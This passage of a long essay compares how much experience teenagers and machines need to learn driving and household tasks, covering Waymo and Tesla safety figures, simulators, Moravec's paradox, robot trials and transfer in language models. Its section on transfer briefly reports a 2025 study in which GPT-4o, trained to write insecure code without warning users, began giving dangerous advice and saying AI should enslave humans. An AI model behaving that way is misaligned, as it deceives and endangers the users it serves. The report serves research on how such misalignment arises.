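A teenager and a self-driving car have to learn the same task on the same roads, so the machines offer a fairly direct test of how much experience driving requires. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a van using a coarse camera image. After about five minutes of copying a person's steering, it could follow a similar road without help. The rest of driving took machines much longer. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a prize for crossing about 140 miles of desert without a driver, but no vehicle got further than about 7 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project became a company called Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

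ALVINN followed simple roads without any evolved ability to move around, so the task evidently requires little inherited ability. Like teenagers, machines learned to steer long before they could handle traffic.

Forecasts about self-driving cars were often far too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. Tesla had just over 1,300 in December 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. Musk was more accurate over a shorter period. In December 2025 he said Tesla would remove the safety monitors from its Austin robotaxis within "three weeks", Electrek reported, and Tesla dates its first miles without an employee on board to 22 January 2026. Outsiders also overestimated Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million rides a week by early 2026 if the growth rate held,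 but in February Fortune (2026) reported just over 400,000.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The service covered 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it gave 1.53 million rides that month, but its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

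Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas as its cars would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death. Its cars had about 3, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. To estimate the human rate, Waymo uses police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

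It also adjusts the injury figure because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to police, which makes the true number about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68). Without this correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a separate comparison by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin,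 where the sample was small.

In February 2026 Fortune quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who thought it was still unknown whether a robotaxi trip was safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The institute's study has since resolved much of that doubt. But the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so beating it is easier than beating an alert driver. There is also too little evidence about deaths, because at the national rate of one per 83 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three in the distance Waymo has covered.

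Waymo's cars showed the largest improvement over human drivers at intersections, where new drivers struggle most. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, while the company would have expected 404 from human drivers. Sensors that face every direction all the time may explain this better than any special understanding of traffic. In rear-end crashes, the improvement was smaller, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. Other drivers may have caused many of these by hitting Waymo's cars from behind, which would help explain the difference.

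### Tesla's two kinds of miles

Most of Tesla's miles come from a different kind of system. FSD (Supervised) steers, brakes and follows a route, but the owner must watch the road and take over when necessary. Owners had driven 16.7 billion miles with it by October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. Over the previous year in North America, cars using it had one major collision per 6.0 million miles, compared with one per 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with modern safety aids.

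These figures measure a person and a machine together. Owners also choose when to switch the system on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, separates the results by type of road, with 69% fewer major collisions on main roads other than highways but only 40% fewer on local streets. It acknowledges that the results don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla also advertises nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. That comparison is weaker because Tesla had to build the average from government samples that record collisions differently, and its cars are newer than most.

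Outsiders can't easily check what went wrong in individual crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found federal records of three more fatal US crashes that list one of Tesla's systems as active, but they were heavily redacted.

Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3.1 million miles with no employee on board by 18 October 2026. Tesla reports zero injuries over that distance, but Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that this count covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, whereas Waymo counts crashes whoever caused them. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be e^−9.1, or about 1 in 9,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Tesla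 also reports hitting no pedestrians or cyclists, but it would have expected human drivers to have only 0.52 such collisions. The chance of seeing none would then be e^−0.52, or 59%, so this result is very weak evidence that the cars are safer for pedestrians and cyclists.

### Remote help and familiar mistakes

None of these cars can drive everywhere a person can. The insurers' institute points out that "Level 5" vehicles, which would need no human help under any conditions, do not exist. Waymo's remote workers respond to requests from its cars and can suggest a path, while Tesla's can assist a robotaxi or take control of it. The companies' mileage totals don't show how often the cars get this help.

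Help can also introduce mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. The same article describes several other failures:

- During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stalled at dead traffic lights. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 of them.
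- In April 2026 an empty car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded stretch of road, because its system had detected that the water might be too deep, and then drove in anyway.
- Over five weeks that spring, cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times.

School buses have been the most persistent problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, but the Austin school district recorded 19 cases in which Waymo's cars didn't. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

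A teenager can learn this rule from one sentence, without a year of engineering. Human drivers still break it very often, but usually through impatience or inattention rather than a failure to understand it. Tesla may have a similar problem, since NHTSA (2026) is considering a petition alleging that its robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones.

### How the cars learn

The simplest way to train a driving network is to make it predict what a human driver did next. Engineers record camera footage and the driver's path, then adjust the network until its predicted path matches the driver's. Tesla describes the core of its system as a network that learned by imitating good human driving. When Tesla introduced this design for city streets, it said the network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

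Pomerleau had already run into the main weakness of imitation. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. When a network drifts a little, the camera images differ from those it was trained on, so it steers worse and drifts further. Pomerleau addressed this by shifting and rotating the recorded images to make the van appear out of position, then calculating the steering that would bring it back.

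Learned simulators extend the same idea by generating what the sensors would have detected if the car had done something the original driver didn't do, which a recording can't show. The Waymo World Model, which the company announced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. It produces camera images with matching readings from lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Engineers can use it to create events the cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. Waymo trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles, and Tesla has built a similar simulator from its fleet's video. These simulators are world models in the sense used earlier, although they run in data centres rather than in the car.

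Large pretrained models contribute knowledge from outside driving. Waymo has adapted Google's Gemini to help interpret rare and complicated scenes. It also trains large driving models in data centres and then trains smaller ones to imitate them, because only the smaller ones can run on a car's computer.

People still do a great deal by hand. They choose the sensors, select the recordings, decide what to penalise in training and write checks that can reject a dangerous path. Waymo also prepares detailed maps and decides where its cars may go. After the San Antonio incident, it stopped sending them down roads with a high risk of flooding, which protects passengers but doesn't teach the cars anything about water.

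### Counting the experience

A 16-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours (16 × 365 × 16). *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that, even counting all of those hours, a teenager learns to drive from at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

Miles become hours when divided by speed. The table assumes 30 miles an hour throughout:

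| Experience counted | Miles | Hours | Multiple of the teenager's waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's test driving by early 2020 | 20 million | 0.67 million | 7 |
| Waymo's driverless miles by June 2026 | 271 million | 9.0 million | 97 |
| Recorded driving that Tesla trains on | about 1 billion | 33 million | about 360 |
| Tesla's supervised miles by October 2026 | 16.7 billion | 557 million | 6,000 |
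| Waymo's simulated miles by 2021 | 20 billion | 667 million | 7,100 |

If Waymo's cars average only 15 miles an hour in city traffic, their hours double and the multiple for their real driverless miles becomes about 190. If Tesla's owners average 60, mostly on highways, their multiple falls to about 3,000. The estimate of three to four orders of magnitude therefore fits Tesla's total and Waymo's simulated miles, but the time Waymo's cars have spent driving real miles without a driver is only about two orders of magnitude longer than the teenager's life.

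A fleet's total mileage is a poor measure of what its system needed to learn. Waymo's cars covered most of their driverless miles after they could already drive, and a system learns little from one more uneventful highway trip after a thousand others. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in July 2026 that the company trained on more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. Tesla elsewhere equates 6.5 billion miles with over 6,000 lifetimes, or roughly a million miles each, so 1,000 lifetimes is about the billion miles shown in the table. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's slightly lower figure of about 880,000 miles per lifetime.

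The first row is the smallest because its count ends just before Waymo opened its public service. Seven teenage lifetimes is surprisingly small, but those cars worked only in the suburbs of one sunny city and relied on maps and much hand-written code. Waymo had also simulated billions of miles by then.

The gap is larger if we count only the part of childhood that concerns traffic. A child who spends an hour a day in or near moving cars has about 5,800 hours of experience by 16, and Waymo's cars have driven without a driver for about 1,500 times as long. The cars also take in more each hour, since a Tesla has eight cameras covering every direction.

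Part of the difference comes from rare events. If a hazard occurs once in a million miles, a company has to drive about a million miles to record it once. Most teenagers won't meet it in their first years of driving, and those who do must rely on what they know from elsewhere, such as what deep water does to a car. The companies also want their cars to drive better than an average adult, which is a higher standard than passing a test. But in every row of the table, the machine has more experience than the teenager, even before simulated miles are added.

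### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with all the data Waymo has collected is unfair, because the teenager also has years of other experience. He therefore imagines giving similar experience to any general learning algorithm that people already know how to build. It would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds such as Minecraft, watching YouTube videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, since that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

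Byrnes's challenge gives the algorithm the same 18 years of experience as a person, but the person starts with evolved priors and the algorithm starts with whatever its designers chose. If the algorithm failed, that would show that something is missing, but not whether it is a better learning method or a better starting point, so a defender of the inheritance argument could accept everything Byrnes says about driving.

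The weaker part of his argument is the claim that somebody would already have done it. Companies with plenty of recorded driving had little reason to test a learner that could manage without it. Cost might also have put them off, though a rough calculation suggests that it wouldn't have been prohibitive. Suppose the model had 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, and that everything a person senses by adulthood comes to 100 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range. Using the earlier rule of 6ND operations, one pass through that experience would take

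$$6\times10^{14}\times10^{11}=6\times10^{25}$$

operations. AI companies had already used more than that to train single models by 2025. Hundreds of passes, or a great deal of imagined practice, would multiply the cost, and no one has shown that a model of this size would learn what a child learns.

In reply, Knoche gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. But two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what Byrnes allows, so even success would not meet Byrnes's challenge. Knoche also accepts that a few ideas are missing, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge transfers to new tasks.

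Waymo has come a little closer with EMMA, a 2024 research model that it built on Gemini, which had already been broadly pretrained. After further training on only about four hours of driving from a public dataset, EMMA predicted drivers' paths very accurately. But the test compared its predictions with what a human driver did over the next few seconds, so EMMA never had to recover from its own mistakes. Other researchers found that a program could score well on the same test using little more than the car's current speed and direction.

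### The size of the computer in the car

Knoche attributes much of self-driving cars' need for data to their small onboard computers. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, or 128 billion bits. At 4 bits per parameter, it could fit 32 billion parameters if it held nothing else. The brain has 3,000 to 5,000 times as many synapses. A network that small might need billions of miles of driving data to compensate for its size.

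Model size could explain most of this particular gap, but only if driving follows the scaling formula that researchers fitted to text. Under that formula, the 8.5-fold saving from unlimited parameters would cut Tesla's training data from about 360 teenage lifetimes to about 42. The 140-fold saving calculated earlier for a small, heavily trained model would cut it to fewer than three.

A more serious difficulty is that the on-board computer limits the size of the network that drives the car, not the one that does the learning. Engineers could train an enormous model on a small amount of driving in a data centre, test it in a simulator, and shrink it to fit the car later. They could also fill the boot of a research car with computers. If size were the only obstacle, they should be able to show a machine learning from so little driving without any new idea, yet neither Waymo nor Tesla has announced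 such a result. The on-board computer better explains why the cars people can ride in still make mistakes than why no machine learns to drive with as little practice as a teenager.

A system also doesn't need to be as large as a brain to drive well. Waymo's on-board networks are far smaller, yet its cars crash less often than human drivers do in the places where they operate. This supports Brooks's view that a machine can drive without being generally intelligent.

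### Cannell's recipe

In 2015 Cannell wrote that creating a superhuman driver would "just" require a realistic driving simulator and a universal learning machine to train in it. He expected the machine to overtake people because it would be better trained and engineers could copy the most successful learners.

The closest test so far supports him on an important point. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained a driving program by having copies of it drive together on simulated roads, with no human driving to imitate. After 1.6 billion kilometres, it beat earlier programs on standard tests, including some that used recordings of real traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. With enough practice and suitable rewards, a fairly general method can evidently learn to merge and give way without copying anybody. However, the program received the positions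 of roads and vehicles directly, much as EMPA received a list of objects, so it didn't have to learn to see.

It practiced for about a billion miles, which at 30 miles an hour would take some 360 teenage lifetimes. A learner can be general even if it learns slowly, so this doesn't contradict Cannell's statement, which sets no limit on practice. But it would fail Byrnes's test by an enormous margin.

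Building a realistic simulator takes more work than it seems, because the simulator has to include people who hesitate, wave each other through and step out from behind buses. Waymo built its simulator from a model pretrained on a vast amount of video and from its own recordings of the road, so making the simulator required much of the experience it was supposed to replace. The driving system also relies on human recordings, maps and hand-written checks, so it isn't purely a product of simulation.

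Cannell was right about the value of copying, because a company can install the same trained network in every car it sells, while each teenager has to learn to drive separately. More than a million cars have Tesla's system, according to Carscoops. Divided among them, the 33 million hours of driving that Tesla trains on come to about 33 hours per car, which is about as long as a teenager's lessons.

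## What general-purpose models and robots show

Machines that do many jobs allow a broader test of the inheritance argument than self-driving cars, which do only one. If people owe much of their ability to evolution, then the skills that have been evolving longest, such as seeing and moving, should be the hardest to build into a machine, and recent ones such as algebra and chess should be the easiest. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

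### Why old skills might be the hardest

Moravec's explanation, quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, is that evolution has had far longer to refine perception and movement than abstract thought. Perception and movement have evolved for about a billion years, so people do both superbly without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and suspected that it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it. On this account, a machine must be more skilled to match people at seeing than at reasoning.

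Old skills also take a lot of calculation. In a passage from 2000 that 7 Degrees of Freedom quotes, Moravec estimated that the retina sends signals about a million small regions of an image about ten times a second. A computer needs hundreds of instructions to produce each of these 10 million signals a second, or more than a billion instructions a second in total. And because the old skills are mostly unconscious, programmers can't write down the rules for them. A chess player can explain a plan, but few people could explain how they hold an egg without dropping or crushing it.

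Both obstacles have shrunk since then. Even a phone can now carry out far more than a billion instructions a second, and a network that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write down the rules. Around 2012, such networks suddenly got much better at recognising objects, although seeing is one of the oldest things animals do. AI as Normal Technology points out that people used to cite vision as an example of the paradox but no longer do.

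At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that language models had succeeded because "language is easy", and that nobody had a domestic robot because the physical world was difficult (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Language is fairly recent, so the success of language models fits Moravec's timetable. But Carruthers thinks grammar requires an evolved mechanism, which suggests that a machine without one should struggle with language. The evolved-specialisation view therefore predicts Moravec's pattern only if older abilities also rely on more special machinery.

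### Selected examples and missing data

AI as Normal Technology mainly objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are trivial and the hard ones seem hopeless.

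This could produce the paradox even if how hard a task is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for machines. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks that people find easy are then also easy for machines. But if researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that people find easy is hard for machines.

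Benjie Holson's "Robot Olympics", for example, is a list of challenges such as spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and turning socks inside out. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested its general robot model on the list because the company had not chosen the tasks itself and so could not have picked ones that suited its robot. But the tasks all look simple to people and are very difficult for robots, so a robot's failure at them would not be evidence for the paradox.

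The objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever people find hard is easy for machines. Moravec's explanation is narrower and concerns the difference between evolutionarily old and new abilities. Researchers could test it by drawing tasks at random from descriptions of people's daily lives and estimating how old the necessary skills are.

One comparison within robotics goes against the idea that abilities which evolved earlier are harder to build into machines. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed a video of a robot skipping down a pavement and remarked that it touched nothing except the ground, according to Fortune (2025). Picking up a bottle or climbing stairs is harder, because the robot has to use vision to correct its movement continuously. Yet animals were walking hundreds of millions of years before primates had hands that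 could grasp a bottle, so grasping should have been the easier problem if evolutionary age determined difficulty.

The supply of data may explain the pattern better. Language models could learn from the internet, but robots have no comparable record of actions. Figure, an American robot maker, uses this point to justify its own approach in Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. *The data black hole at the center of AI* offers indirect evidence that data matters more than clever methods. Openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, and competitors can collect training data by questioning a private model but can't discover its training methods that way. However, researchers change jobs and publish their methods, which could also explain the rapid catching up.

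Data may explain why machines learned algebra before housework, but it doesn't explain why a robot needs so much data about housework when a person doesn't. The inheritance argument could explain that difference, as could the claim that people have a better learning method.

### Mathematics and long software tasks

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. He credits Claude with the crucial steps. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

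A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Lean can confirm that an argument proves a stated theorem, but someone still has to check that the theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. The volunteers therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement, which experts had already examined. Dozens of people built the program and got identical results. Several checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

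This followed six months of other results, listed in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May an OpenAI model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

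The Riemann proof is also a piece of software, probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Models have improved quickly at ordinary programming too. In March 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that the best models had an even chance of completing software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour, and that this task length was doubling roughly every seven months. By late 2026 the best models could often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

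Machines succeeded at mathematics before housework, as Moravec expected, though his reason for expecting this fits less well. He thought reasoning was not very difficult in itself, and he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which used hand-written rules to work out how to stack blocks. But the Riemann hypothesis resisted mathematicians for 167 years, and Alpöge said that a written version of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. The method that succeeded was also a general one, a large network trained on a vast amount of data, which is broadly how machines learned to recognise objects.

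Quick and reliable feedback probably helped a great deal. If a model writes a faulty step in Lean, the checker rejects it and the model can quickly try again. AI as Normal Technology expects slower progress in law, where no program can instantly identify the good arguments among a million. Yudkowsky is much more alarmed but draws a similar boundary. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

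Even a testable skill can be hard to train if practice is slow. Anyone can see whether a robot has made a bed, but each attempt takes minutes, and someone has to unmake the bed before the next one.

### Robots at work and at home

About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most do fixed routines in places that engineers have arranged for them. Even humanoid robots have mainly worked under such conditions. Over ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network for the trial. Engineers fit factories to robots, just as they fitted roads to human drivers, so success in a factory is weak evidence of general ability.

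Homes are a better test because they differ and nobody has arranged them for a robot. In September 2026 Figure tried its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes near San Francisco where the company had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners nearly met, or make a bed. An attempt failed if the robot only partly finished the chore or if a person stepped in for safety.

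Figure trained two versions of the system on the same examples of these chores, which it had recorded elsewhere. One version started from random values, while the other had first trained on Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Everything else was the same. The version without Index succeeded in about 9% of attempts and the version with it in 56%, or 237 out of 420, according to Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*.

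This is good evidence for the data explanation. Watching people helped a robot with a different body handle towels it had never seen, without any new built-in knowledge of cloth. But Helix had practised all three chores elsewhere, so the test measured whether it could do familiar jobs in unfamiliar homes, not whether it could learn a new job quickly. It also needed a great deal of video. Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, so every two days the collection gains more hours than a 16-year-old has spent awake.

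A robot with a completion rate of 56% can also be fairly good at each step. One that succeeded with 96% of toys would clear a room of 15 toys only 54% of the time (0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.54). People need a household robot to be far more reliable than this. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years.

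The companies that put robots in homes still rely heavily on people. Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up, has eight humanoids that had done nearly 100 cleaning jobs in San Francisco by the autumn of 2026. Human operators watch through cameras and steer the robots with help from software, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*. The robots can make beds, clean toilets and load dishwashers this way. Customers pay nothing, but Tau keeps the recordings to train future models. The American company 1X sells a $20,000 robot called NEO that does basic chores by itself, and company staff can guide it remotely through harder ones.

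Controlling a humanoid through a headset is, like driving, a skill people didn't evolve for. Yet *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm within hours. If a robot can make a bed under human control but not by itself, its body can't be the main obstacle. The inheritance argument applies here too, since the operator already knows how to handle sheets.

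Some of the trouble lies in the hardware. In an early demonstration for journalists, NEO took more than a minute to fetch water from a fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it almost fell while closing a dishwasher. A person in a headset was controlling it the whole time, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Even a perfect artificial mind might have looked clumsy in the same body.

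### The general factor in people and in models

Psychologists use "general" in a narrower, measurable sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every broad set of mental tests. They summarise it with the general factor, or *g*, the weighted total that best captures how people's scores rise and fall together. It typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation in people's scores.

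This percentage depends on how closely the tests agree. If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the largest common component accounts for the share

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

With ten tests and correlations of 0.4, that is 46%. With correlations of 0.83, it is 85%.

The results for language models are near the higher figure. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues got about 80% from a smaller and more varied set of models. Much of the remaining variation was between models that were good at mathematics and programming and models that were better at other things. In 2023 another group, led by Ryan Burnell, concluded that three related abilities (reasoning, comprehension and predicting text) described 29 models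 better than a single ability did.

Leaderboards mix small, old models with large, new ones, so correlated scores don't show that models have more general intelligence than people. In a group of children aged 3 to 16, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all increase with age. Similarly, companies tend to improve a model's size, data and training methods at the same time, which raises all its scores. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of one another. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a general factor, in 591 models, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or what the models had already been taught.

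The smaller patterns may not last. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group, found that the second-largest pattern in recent scores distinguished models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models showed it most clearly, but a year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Researchers also disagree about what explains the human factor. Chiappe and MacDonald think it reflects real mechanisms, especially working memory, which evolved to deal with new problems. They compare it with inventiveness in animals, which is more common in birds with relatively large forebrains. House sparrows, for example, have learned to trigger the automatic doors of a bus station. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a common factor can appear without any general ability. If each test draws on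 a random selection of many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them, so their scores will correlate. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help each other grow, as reading helps with vocabulary.

The general factor of intelligence, *g*, describes how people differ, so a mechanism that everyone has equally does not contribute to it. A mind made entirely of evolved modules could produce a strong general factor if some people had healthier neurons, which would help every module. If people differed mainly in what they had practised, the factor could be weak even though each mind had one general learner. The general factor is therefore poor evidence for either account of the mind, and equally poor evidence about what happens inside a language model.

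### What training on code and mathematics does elsewhere

Transfer is more informative, because researchers can change one part of a model's training and see what else changes. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained some models on text alone and others on text and computer code. Adding code improved programming performance twelvefold, but the gains outside programming were small, at most 8.2% in reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on questions about the world.

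Training on code can also make models worse at some tasks. The same year, Jackson Petty and two colleagues raised the proportion of code in the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. The models became better at arithmetic and at tasks with a strict output format, but worse at some tasks that depended on grammar or knowledge of the world. Part of the decline may have come from training on less text of other kinds.

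Maggie Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they examined more than 20 models that developers had trained further on reasoning, mostly in mathematics. Most of the models gained little in other subjects. The training method made a large difference. Models that copied worked solutions often got worse at unrelated tasks, while models that learned by trial and error from rewards tended to keep their other abilities and sometimes improved them.

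Narrow training sometimes has broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, its answers then sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. Something in the model must have affected both its code and its advice, which we would not expect if the model were a collection of separate skills.

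Skills learned on one robot can transfer to another. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a model trained on the whole collection succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratory's own model. Where data was plentiful, a small general model did worse than the specialist model, and only a much larger one did better. Generality evidently hurts performance when the network is small, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but the disadvantage can disappear as the network grows. Some ability also transfers from language to movement. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed to control a body, learned on its own to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm.

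People also often transfer little of what they learn to other tasks. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found that practice at estimating the areas of some shapes helped only a little with others. More recent reviews by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises do little for unrelated abilities. If weak transfer from mathematics is evidence that a machine isn't a general learner, then weak transfer in people must be evidence that they aren't general learners either.

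### Human priors at second hand

These models, like GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI games, may have got many of their priors from human text. The people who wrote it divided the world into objects, causes and intentions, and wrote mostly about what matters to people.

The Riemann proof shows how much a model can rely on earlier work. Alpöge began with a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The finished program uses Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians built over many years. When Claude made partial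 progress on the zeros of Riemann's function in August 2026, Anthropic likewise said that Claude had drawn on decades of earlier research. Human mathematicians also depend on their predecessors, and people don't conclude from this that they can't think for themselves.

Models' mistakes give more direct evidence. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, were more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding was no harder. Models have improved a lot since then, but the error shows how expectations learned from human text can affect a task that doesn't need them.

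Second-hand inheritance may explain Moravec's paradox. People write down what they had to learn deliberately, such as algebra, law and programming. They rarely write down how to pull a sheet tight or keep their balance on a stair, because every reader can already do it. Text therefore passes on recent skills in detail and leaves out most of the old ones, which Figure is trying to record on video. Moravec's billion years of evolution would then matter mainly because they made some skills so automatic that nobody wrote them down.

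The objection only slightly weakens the general-learner view. The BabyLM models learned grammar without a module for it, and larger models have learned algebra in the same way. Children also learn from people who already know a great deal. But the models can't show whether the same method would have produced broad capability without the products of evolved minds.

Researchers could investigate this by changing what a model learns from or what it has to do:

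| Experiment | Expected result if human priors do most of the work | Expected result if the learning method does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a large model only on simulations and recordings of nature, then give it unfamiliar games | It learns slowly | It learns about as fast as a model trained on text |
| Remove a whole branch of mathematics from the text, then supply only its basic definitions | It makes little progress | It rediscovers much of the branch |
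| Reverse the usual meanings in a game, as Dubey and colleagues did | It struggles much as people do | It adapts quickly |

Small versions of the first experiment already exist. The abstract grids contained no human writing, but they only prepared a model to learn from human text. AlphaZero mastered chess without any human games, but it received the rules and a clear signal of who had won.

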